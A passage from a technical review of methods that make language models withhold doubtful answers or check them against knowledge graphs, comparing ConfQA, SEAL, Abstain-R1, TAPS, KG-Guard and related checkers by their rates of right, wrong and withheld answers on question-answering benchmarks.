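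On DBpedia, the training removed 20.8 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 20.5 right ones. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones rose only from 26.0 to 26.3 points. By the rule used for thresholds, ConfQA is worthwhile on these questions only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. The trained model was still more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones. Withholding the same number at random would have left 12.2% of questions with a wrong answer, instead of 5.2%. On SimpleQA, the training removed about two wrong answers for each right one lost, a better ratio than on DBpedia, because the original model was wrong more often than right.

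Dropping the instruction after training makes the effect milder. On DBpedia, the model then got 49.0% of questions right and 17.5% wrong, which removed 8.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 3.0 right ones. Putting the instruction back removed another 12.3 wrong answers but lost another 17.5 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. The researchers recommend leaving the instruction out to preserve right answers and including it to minimise wrong ones, but there is no setting between the two.

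The training worked less well on smaller models, which the share of wrong answers alone does not show. On SimpleQA, two small models learned to answer less often but not which of their answers to trust. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 74.5% to 13.1% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 3.8% to 0.8%. About 94% of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 95% before. Gemma-3-4B's error rate among answered questions fell only from 96% to 93%. On CRAG, both models did learn which answers to withhold, and Qwen's error rate among answered questions fell from 68% to 44%.

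The training hardly affected other abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 82.7 before and 82.8 after.

### Other ways to label the training answers

Two methods from 2024 also train a model on its own right and wrong answers. R-Tuning adds a question about whether the model is sure, and trains the model to end its answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A program then removes the unsure answers. IDK uses a stricter test of knowledge. Meta's version labeled a training question with a refusal unless the model answered it correctly in at least four of five attempts. Meta reimplemented both methods for the DBpedia questions, so the original versions might do better or worse.

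| Training method | DBpedia: right (%) | Wrong (%) | Error among answered (%) | CRAG: right (%) | Wrong (%) | Error among answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfQA | 31.5 | 5.2 | 14 | 39.4 | 4.4 | 10 |
| R-Tuning | 24.5 | 7.7 | 24 | 31.6 | 13.4 | 30 |
| IDK | 17.0 | 1.5 | 8 | 20.7 | 1.1 | 5 |

R-Tuning gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than ConfQA on both test sets. On CRAG, 30% of the answers it gave were wrong, the same share as for the untrained model, so it withheld answers no better than chance. The Meta researchers suspect that R-Tuning's labels are the cause, because the labels include the true answer even for questions the model got wrong. This would have the same effect as training on the DBpedia answer for every question.

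IDK had the lowest error rate but answered very few questions. Compared with ConfQA, it gave about four fewer right answers on DBpedia for each additional wrong answer it avoided, and nearly six fewer on CRAG. On SimpleQA it answered less than 1% of questions.

### Searching when the model is unsure

A system can also treat "I am unsure" as a signal to look the answer up. ConfRAG starts a search and sends the question to ConfQA at the same time. If ConfQA gives an answer and the question is not about facts that change over time, the system cancels the search and returns that answer. Otherwise, the search finishes and the original Llama-3.1-70B answers from the web and knowledge graph results.

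| Test set and method | Right (%) | Withheld (%) | Wrong (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, memory only | 20.0 | 44.1 | 35.9 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA, always search | 78.1 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1.90 |
| SimpleQA, ConfRAG | 77.2 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 1.80 |
| CRAG, memory only | 58.7 | 15.6 | 25.7 | 0.48 |
| CRAG, always search | 61.1 | 15.1 | 23.8 | 1.90 |
| CRAG, ConfRAG | 62.3 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 1.28 |

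ConfRAG was about as accurate as searching every time. It saved 0.6 seconds on a typical CRAG question but only 0.1 seconds on SimpleQA, where ConfQA expressed uncertainty on 93% of questions, so the search was nearly always necessary.

Searching also brought back many of the errors that ConfQA had removed. On CRAG, ConfQA alone answered 39.4% of questions correctly and 4.4% incorrectly. If ConfRAG kept those answers, searching added 22.9 percentage points of correct answers and 19.1 of incorrect ones, so about 45% of the answers given after a search were wrong. The same calculation gives about 12% on SimpleQA. The researchers attribute the weak CRAG results to questions that require reasoning over the search results, which their simple retrieval system handles poorly. The original Llama, without ConfQA's training, reads those results, so it needs its own confidence check.

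ConfRAG is a poor fit for a system whose answers must be traceable to its own knowledge base, because it saves time by returning remembered answers without looking anything up. A system answering from a hospital's records should always search them, and ConfQA's uncertainty about a remembered answer would not show whether the retrieved facts are sufficient.

### A token that stands for doubt

ConfQA labels a whole answer as known or unknown. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to single tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to give each correct token as much probability as possible, even when the model never learned the fact. Their method, SEAL, adds a rejection token to the vocabulary and assigns part of the training target to it:

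`share for rejection token = τ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))`

The setting τ, normally 0.5, caps this share. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the most probable token has 0.4. The share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, so the training target is 0.375 for the rejection token and 0.625 for the correct one. If the correct token is already the most probable, the share is zero, and an extra penalty pushes the rejection token's probability towards zero.

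In the main experiments, SEAL never abstains. It compares several candidate answers as it generates them and favours those in which the rejection token has a low probability. With Llama-3-8B, this raised accuracy on PopQA from 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning to 39.0%, and on TriviaQA from 64.1% to 66.5%. The model had scored 67.0% on TriviaQA before any fine-tuning, so on that test SEAL recovered most of the accuracy lost in ordinary fine-tuning but did not improve on the original model.

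SEAL can also refuse by letting the model write the rejection token. When the token appears, SEAL discards the unfinished answer and returns a refusal. Huang and colleagues report that this method beat R-Tuning at several settings of τ, both in accuracy on questions the model knew and in refusals on those it did not.

They also measured the rejection token's probability on 500 PopQA questions, half of which the model knew. The probability was below 0.1 for 75.2% of the known questions, and the token was among the three most probable for 77.8% of the unknown ones. A model that always writes its most probable token would refuse fewer of the unknown questions, because it refuses only when the rejection token ranks first. A developer with access to token probabilities could instead make the model refuse whenever the rejection token's probability exceeds a threshold, and adjust that threshold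 after training. In a system that writes graph queries, the token might also show which part of the query the model is unsure about, such as the choice between "illustrator" and "writer". This use is untested, because the experiments covered only answers from memory.

### Recognising questions without an answer

ConfQA and SEAL deal with facts the model does not know. Liang and colleagues deal with questions that cannot be answered from the information given, such as a mathematics problem with a missing condition. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on examples and then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

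| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | none possible | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains what is missing |

The model also earns a point for following the required format. These rewards encourage the model to detect unanswerable questions, but not to decline answerable ones when it lacks the knowledge to answer them, because a wrong guess on an answerable question earns more than a refusal. If the model would get half of all answerable questions right, refusing has the higher expected reward only when the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable, or more than 83% if the model cannot explain what is missing.

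On a test of about 2,900 questions, the trained model, Abstain-R1, refused 68.1% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 9.4% before training. It correctly explained what information was missing for 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy on those questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%.

When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of training, the model reached 67.5% accuracy on answerable questions and almost never refused one. Learning to abstain lowered that accuracy by about ten points, a loss that the comparison with the untrained model does not show. When they trained the model to abstain without penalizing needless refusals, it refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

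The skill transferred only partly to new material. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not in the training data, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%.

Rewarding a correct explanation could work well for knowledge bases. In a test set like GrailQAbility, the researchers know which type, relation, entity or fact they deleted. They could reward a model for identifying the deleted item, which would help it distinguish a missing relation from a missing fact.

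### Deciding from a graph whether to answer

In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model, called the planner, to choose whether to answer a question, ask the user for a detail, or abstain. For each question, the planner receives up to 12 triples from a knowledge graph, along with lists of the known and missing information. A program extracted the graph from the text passages of four question-answering datasets. A separate component carries out the planner's choice.

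The planner abstained on 58.1% of the questions where it should have. The best system without training, which combined several thresholds with a prompt to judge whether a question was answerable, did so on 13.3%. Average F1 over the three choices (answering, abstaining and asking) was 55.6% for the planner and 35.3% for the system without training. However, the two systems were tested on different questions. The planner's F1 was 71.2% for answering and 63.4% for abstaining, but only 32.6% for asking.

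These scores are probably too high, because the planner's input contains hints about the right choice. The program that built the examples included triples marking unknown information when the correct choice was to ask, and removed them when it was to answer. The list of missing information was also always empty for questions labelled as answerable. A real system has no such labels, so it could not prepare the input this way.

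*PassiveQA* also reports that hallucinations fell from 42.7% to 33.8%. In the results section, this drop comes from the untrained system with thresholds, although the abstract lists it among the planner's results. Better retrieval without a decision to abstain had raised the rate to 51.7%.

Two of Baidya's examples suggest what the planner learned. In the first, the question was whether a contract forbids reverse engineering. The graph contained nothing relevant, and the planner correctly abstained. In the second, the question was what Iceland's GDP is. The graph contained triples about Iceland's location and nickname but nothing about its economy. The planner chose to answer, and the next component made up a figure.

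The second case matters more, since a program can detect an empty retrieval. The same problem arises when a knowledge base records which books Blake wrote but not which he illustrated. Baidya suggests adding training examples in which the entity is present but the triples are about something else.

### Controlling abstention without training for it

A model trained to say it is unsure is hard to compare with other models, because training fixes how often it abstains. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right gives fewer wrong answers than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. But the second model might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

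*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, from October 2026, therefore compares methods at the same answer rate. It splits the error among answered questions into parts:

`error among answered = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c`

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is the answer rate. G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A trained version withholds 40 answers, 28 of which would have been wrong, and corrects 3 others. That leaves 9 wrong answers among the 60 it gives, an error rate of 15%.

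The researchers applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on wrong. A threshold on the original model's semantic entropy did as well, at 84.6%, while a threshold on its average token probability reached only 59.5%. TruthRL had a lower error rate than either threshold, but its advantage over semantic entropy came from giving more right answers, not from choosing better which questions to abstain on.

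This suggested training the model only to answer correctly and then applying a confidence threshold, a method called TAPS. Its best confidence score came from a probe like the one in *LatentRefusal*, but trained to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives each method's average error on the questions it answered. Within a row, every method answers the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method.

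| Model trained to abstain | Its error (%) | Original model with semantic entropy threshold (%) | TAPS with probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |

A threshold on the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Beating TruthRL also required training for accuracy, and the margin was small. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average advantage was 1.5 points. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, its error rate was 0.3 points higher.

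The stronger argument for TAPS is that a developer can control how often the model answers by changing one number. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining meant retraining the model, and in eight of nine settings it moved the answer rate by less than five points. However, accuracy training made two of the confidence scores, semantic entropy and token probabilities, less informative for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training, so a developer should refit it whenever the model changes.

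All these questions had answers, and the models used no retrieved facts. Training a model to abstain may still be worthwhile for questions that a knowledge base cannot answer, as TIARA's results on GrailQAbility suggest. A developer could therefore train the model to abstain on examples with missing facts and relations, and use an adjustable confidence threshold to withhold other doubtful answers.

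## Checking each answer against the graph

A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and add a separate program that checks each returned entity against the retrieved subgraph. This program might catch errors that the model repeats in every sample, which checks based on the model's own confidence tend to miss. Sawczyn and colleagues built such a program, KG-Guard, and tested it on the Llama-4-Scout answers described earlier. About half of those answers were wrong on WebQSP, and seven in ten were wrong on CWQ and PUGG.

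### How KG-Guard works

KG-Guard needs only the question, the subgraph and the returned entities, so it also works with models available only through an API.

1. A ready-made text encoder turns the question, the entity names and the relation names into vectors of 1,024 numbers.
2. KG-Guard appends two short learned vectors to each entity's vector. One marks whether it is a topic entity, and the other marks whether the answering model returned it.
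3. It adds a node for the question to the subgraph and links that node to the topic entities.
4. A small neural network passes messages along the links in two rounds. In each round, every node updates its vector using those of its neighbours and the names of the relations that join them, and the network learns how much weight each neighbour deserves.
5. A classifier combines the final vector of each returned entity with the question's vector and gives the probability that the answer is wrong.

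Suppose the model answers *The BFG* when asked which book Quentin Blake illustrated. In the first round, the question node passes its content to Blake's node. In the second, Blake's node passes it to *The BFG* along the "designer" link. The book's final vector can then reflect both the question and the book's link to Blake.

Training adjusts only 2.5 million of KG-Guard's 358 million parameters, because the text encoder stays fixed.

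The graph matters most on WebQSP, where a version that used only the question scored 11.4 points lower. Relation names matter less than the Blake example suggests. GraphSAGE, a network that ignores them, scored 79.2 on WebQSP, compared with 82.0 for the full system. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the small gap suggests that KG-Guard detects many wrong answers by what they are and where they sit in the subgraph, neither of which would separate "designer" from "illustrator".

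### Comparison with sampling and model judges

Sawczyn and colleagues compared KG-Guard with four other checkers. SelfCheckGPT runs the same question through the answering model ten more times and scores an entity by the share of those answers that omit it. GPT-5-mini and Llama-4-Scout judged the answers with access to the subgraph, the answering model's summary of its reasoning and the triples it cited. The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify answers.

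Here, F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong answers that the checker flags.

| Checker | WebQSP: F1 | AUC-PR | CWQ: F1 | AUC-PR | PUGG: F1 | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa | 63.7 | 70.2 | 87.7 | 95.5 | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 61.2 | 52.8 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.1 |
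| GPT-5-mini | 59.2 | 65.5 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 88.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.0 | 57.5 | 61.2 | 82.0 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Flag every answer | 65.9 | 49.1 | 83.5 | 71.7 | 83.5 | 71.6 |

An earlier version of the paper ranked KG-Guard first on all three test sets. In the current results, it has the highest F1 only on WebQSP, while RoBERTa is slightly ahead on CWQ and SelfCheckGPT on PUGG.

The last row shows why F1 is a poor guide here. Most answers in each validation set were wrong, so a program that always predicts the more common class flags every answer as wrong, and the user would never receive one. On CWQ, 71.7% of answers are wrong, so this program has a precision of 71.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 83.5, which is within a point of SelfCheckGPT and GPT-5-mini.

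The problem shows up in AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall as the threshold moves. A checker that cannot rank answers scores no higher than the share of answers that are wrong. KG-Guard scores far above flagging everything on all three sets. SelfCheckGPT's 52.8 on WebQSP is barely above the 49.1 for flagging everything, so agreement between samples gave almost no information about which of these answers were wrong. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because their yes-or-no verdicts leave no threshold to move.

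Precision and recall also indicate how many correct answers the system would lose with each checker if it withheld every flagged answer. The table gives approximate numbers per 1,000 answers.

| Test set and checker | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, KG-Guard | 400 | 70 | 49% | 17% |
| WebQSP, SelfCheckGPT | 340 | 290 | 49% | 40% |
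| WebQSP, GPT-5-mini | 220 | 40 | 49% | 36% |
| CWQ, KG-Guard | 650 | 110 | 72% | 29% |
| CWQ, SelfCheckGPT | 630 | 150 | 72% | 40% |
| CWQ, GPT-5-mini | 550 | 40 | 72% | 41% |
| PUGG, KG-Guard | 670 | 190 | 72% | 33% |
| PUGG, SelfCheckGPT | 620 | 110 | 72% | 36% |
| PUGG, GPT-5-mini | 510 | 30 | 72% | 45% |

KG-Guard clearly beats agreement between samples on WebQSP and CWQ, where it withholds more wrong answers and fewer right ones. On PUGG it withholds about two thirds of the right answers. It withholds about 50 more wrong answers there than SelfCheckGPT does, but also about 80 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. GPT-5-mini misses many wrong answers but seldom flags a right one.

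A developer can adjust KG-Guard's threshold to suit the harm done by wrong answers. Its probabilities are well calibrated, with an ECE of 2.3 percentage points on CWQ, 4.5 on PUGG and 8.4 on WebQSP, where it is mildly overconfident. Under the earlier rule, the system should withhold any answer whose probability of being wrong exceeds 0.25 if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good.

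When Llama-4-Scout judged its own answers on WebQSP, it flagged only 27.6% of the wrong ones, and its F1 was lower than that of random guessing (49.6). Perhaps it misread the subgraph the same way when judging as when answering. These tests show that a trained checker can beat sampling and model judges, but none of them included token probabilities, so they don't show that it beats every confidence score.

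Two other kinds of checker have been tested under easier or different conditions. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* uses signals from inside the answering model. Its test questions need one hop in a graph about films, and its subgraphs start from the shortest paths to the gold answers, so the evidence is always present. *KnowHalu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) checks free-text answers instead of entities. It first rejects answers that are true but don't answer the question, such as "European languages" for the main language of Barcelona. It then splits the question into steps and checks each against retrieved facts. With a 7-billion-parameter judge and facts from Wikipedia, its average accuracy was 66.9% using triples, 69.1% using passages and 72.3% using both.

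### A checker for each system

KG-Guard needs labelled answers from the system it will check. Its training set had 8,677 labelled answers for WebQSP and 33,206 for CWQ, far more than most developers have for a private knowledge base. Developers can avoid labelling the system's answers by training KG-Guard on existing questions and gold answers, so that it learns to recognise right answers in general. With the same amount of training data, this lowered F1 only from 82.0 to 81.4 on WebQSP, but from 87.4 to 81.7 on CWQ and from 84.3 to 71.3 on PUGG.

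The best checker also depends on the system being checked. When Sawczyn and colleagues replaced Llama-4-Scout with G-Retriever, which fine-tunes a language model to choose answers from the subgraph, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 on all three test sets. It scored 85.9 on WebQSP, 88.4 on CWQ and 90.5 on PUGG, compared with 77.4, 86.4 and 86.9 for KG-Guard. KG-Guard still had the higher AUC-PR on WebQSP and CWQ. Since a model judge needs no training, a developer could try one first and train a detector only if the judge misses too many errors.

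Neither approach helps with needless abstentions. KG-Guard classifies entities in the subgraph, so it cannot tell whether "unknown" was the right response.

### Sending flagged answers back

As an alternative to withholding flagged answers, Sawczyn and colleagues had Llama-4-Scout revise them. They gave the model the question, the subgraph, its last response and the names of the flagged entities. KG-Guard then checked the new answer, and the process repeated for up to five rounds.

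| Test set | F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 → 72.5 | 42.8 → 60.4 |
| CWQ | 57.2 → 71.7 | 51.1 → 68.8 |
| PUGG | 53.1 → 67.2 | 45.3 → 62.3 |

F1, measured here on the answers themselves, rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model returned the whole gold set and nothing else. Most of the improvement came in the first round, so a developer can save computation by stopping after it. Many answers were still flagged after the fifth round.

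These gains cannot all come from newly found facts. Every round uses the same subgraph, and only 39.9% of CWQ subgraphs contained a gold answer, yet exact match on CWQ reached 68.8%. The scoring must either count "unknown" as correct when the subgraph has no gold answer or leave those questions out. If it counts "unknown", part of the improvement comes from the model replacing wrong answers with "unknown". That would still help the user, but only another search could find the missing answer.

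The experiment also does not separate the value of the flags from the effect of asking the model again. A control in which the model simply reconsidered its answer, as in Ca2KG, would show how much KG-Guard's choice of entities contributed.

### Treating missing facts as unknown

A checker also needs a rule for missing triples. If no triple links Blake to a book as its illustrator, either he did not illustrate it or nobody recorded that he did. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (Kitzelmann, 2026) proposes rejecting an answer only when the graph contradicts it. The method extracts simple constraints from the question and assigns one of three values to each constraint.

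| Constraint | Example | If the graph has the type or triple | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | the answer is a drug compound | satisfied | violated |
| Relation | it treats disease D | satisfied | unknown |
| Exclusion | it does not cause side effect S | violated | unknown |

The system removes any answer that violates a constraint. It ranks the others by support, the share of type and relation constraints that the graph satisfies.

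Kitzelmann tested this on Hetionet, a biomedical knowledge graph. Filtering raised precision from 0.66 to 0.70 for questions about which compounds treat a disease, and from 0.17 to 0.62 for questions that also excluded a side effect. The system lost no right answers, but the test guaranteed this because the right answers came from the graph itself. Kitzelmann mixed them with wrong answers, including entities of the wrong type and compounds that cause the excluded side effect, rather than using a language model's answers. The gains therefore depend on how many errors of each kind the test contained.

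Removing 10% of the relevant links lowered precision on the exclusion questions to 0.53, because a compound passes if the record of its side effect is missing. For a medical user, wrongly including a compound is more dangerous than wrongly leaving one out.

A system that treats missing facts as unknown also keeps many answers that researchers in this field would call invented. For the Blake question, *The BFG* has the right type but its illustrator relation is unknown, so the system keeps it with a support of one half, while *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* has full support. A system whose answers must be traceable to its knowledge base could require full support. In Kitzelmann's test, with 10% of the links removed, right answers had an average support of 0.95. Each had two constraints that count towards support, and the type constraint always held, so about one right answer in ten had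 lost its relation, and this requirement would have withheld it.

### Deriving the answer separately

A program can also work out its own answer and return it only when there is good reason to trust it. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that copies relation chains from similar training questions. For each WebQSP question, the program finds the ten most similar training questions, ignoring the topic entity's name. Each one counts as a vote for the chain in its annotated query, and closer matches have more weight. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", 89% of the vote went to a chain that leads from a person to a marriage record and then to the spouse. Following this chain from Lenin gives Nadezhda Krupskaya.

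The answer passes the derivability check if the chain has at least 60% of the vote, the graph has the facts to test any conditions attached to it, and the chain leads to at least one entity that meets them. On CWQ, the program uses 20 similar questions and requires 80% of the vote. A stricter rule, the precision gate, also requires the chain to lead to exactly one answer.

| Rule | WebQSP: answer rate | Right when answered | CWQ: answer rate | Right when answered |
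|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivability check | 45.6% | 78.7% | 11.8% | 52.0% |
| Precision gate | 19.0% | 91.3% | 5.5% | 96.4% |
| Precision gate, new questions | 17.6% | 89.8% | 4.9% | 95.9% |

An answer counts as right only if it matches the whole gold set. Jwa and colleagues defined the precision gate after seeing its CWQ test results, so they fixed the rules and then repeated the test on 500 WebQSP and 1,501 CWQ questions they had set aside. The new results supported the earlier ones.

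The error rate of 4% to 10% is far lower than any other in this section, but the gate allows answers to only about one in six WebQSP questions and one in twenty CWQ questions. These questions are also easy. GPT-5 correctly answered 93.3% of the CWQ test questions that passed the gate when it read the facts the program had selected.

The derivability check shows that a chain leads to an answer, but the chain may not match the question. For example, if most questions similar to the Blake question asked who wrote a book, the program could follow "writer" and return *Snuff*. Of the 158 wrong WebQSP answers that passed the check, 55 came from a chain that no annotator had used for that question. The other 103 came from a suitable chain, but most included extra entities, usually because the similar questions had not supplied a necessary condition.

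The check can also miss a gap in the evidence. Jwa and colleagues deleted a needed fact from each of 1,438 sets of WebQSP facts, and the check still passed 419 of them because the remaining facts led to some answer. They caught all 419 by also running the chain on the whole graph and requiring the same answers. This extra step reveals facts that retrieval left out, but not facts missing from the knowledge base.

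The method depends on having annotated questions like the new ones. In the WebQSP test set, 63 questions had chains that never appeared in training. Four of these passed the check, and all four answers were wrong.

### Few facts have a second path

The derivability check assumes that every fact is true. Jwa and colleagues added a consistency check that compares facts with each other. Suppose one triple lists Mary as Sam's sister and a false one lists Sam as her parent. The sister triple provides a second path between the two people that conflicts with the false triple. If a graph has no written rules about family relations, the check learns from random paths through the graph by counting which relations usually hold between the two ends of each path.

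The learned version detected 83% to 100% of the contradictions that the researchers planted in small sets of facts, but planting a contradiction usually created the second path needed to detect it. In the unaltered WebQSP and CWQ sets, only 451 of 17,881 facts between named entities (2.5%) had a second path. Another 2.2% used a relation that normally has a single value, such as place of birth, so a second value would expose a conflict. The check had nothing to compare the other 95% with.

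Even a second path may provide little evidence. In the small base, a path through *The BFG* and Roald Dahl joins Blake to *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, but it doesn't show who illustrated the book. Among the WebQSP and CWQ facts that had a second path and had not been confirmed as errors, the check flagged 27.6%. The researchers had set it to falsely flag only 1% of consistent sets, but most of those sets had no second path, so the check could hardly ever flag them.

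Retrieving more facts supplies more paths but doesn't solve the problem. At least one fact had a second path in 92.7% of the 100-triple sets that SubgraphRAG retrieved. When Jwa and colleagues added a reversed fact to 165 such sets, the check flagged only 1.2% of them, the same share as before.

### False facts in the knowledge base

False facts already in the graph are an open problem for all these methods. For 1,132 WebQSP questions, Jwa and colleagues replaced the object of a needed fact in the graph before the program selected its evidence. For 43.1% of these questions, the program returned a wrong answer that neither check detected. The consistency check caught only two of the altered facts that had led to an answer.

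KG-Guard and Kitzelmann's constraints also use the graph as their evidence, and Kitzelmann explicitly assumes that the graph's triples are true. If the small base wrongly listed Blake as the illustrator of *Snuff*, a checker would have good reason to accept that answer, which would be wrong but not invented.

Real errors are hard to count. Jwa and colleagues compared facts with Wikidata and estimated that 1.7% of the named facts they could check were wrong (95% interval 0.4% to 3.6%). Language models made the difficult judgments, and the estimate rose to 4.2% when GPT-5 relabelled the facts. Of the 18 errors confirmed in the selected evidence, only two had a second path. The check flagged both but also gave seven correct facts the same scores. In larger sets of facts built around known errors, its scores separated false facts from true ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.52).

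Damage to the graph can also weaken a checker that works well otherwise. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tested one that compares medical answers with UMLS, a large collection of medical terms and relations. The checker performed worse when the researchers added 20% random false links or deleted 20% of the entities.

*Less is More* (2025) offers a partial remedy for errors in graphs that a language model extracts from documents. Another model scores each triple for reliability, and the system drops those below a threshold. This applies the confidence threshold to the knowledge base instead of the answer. A model shown only a triple can judge whether it is plausible, but a false entry in a patient's record may also be plausible, and finding it requires comparing the triple with the original record.
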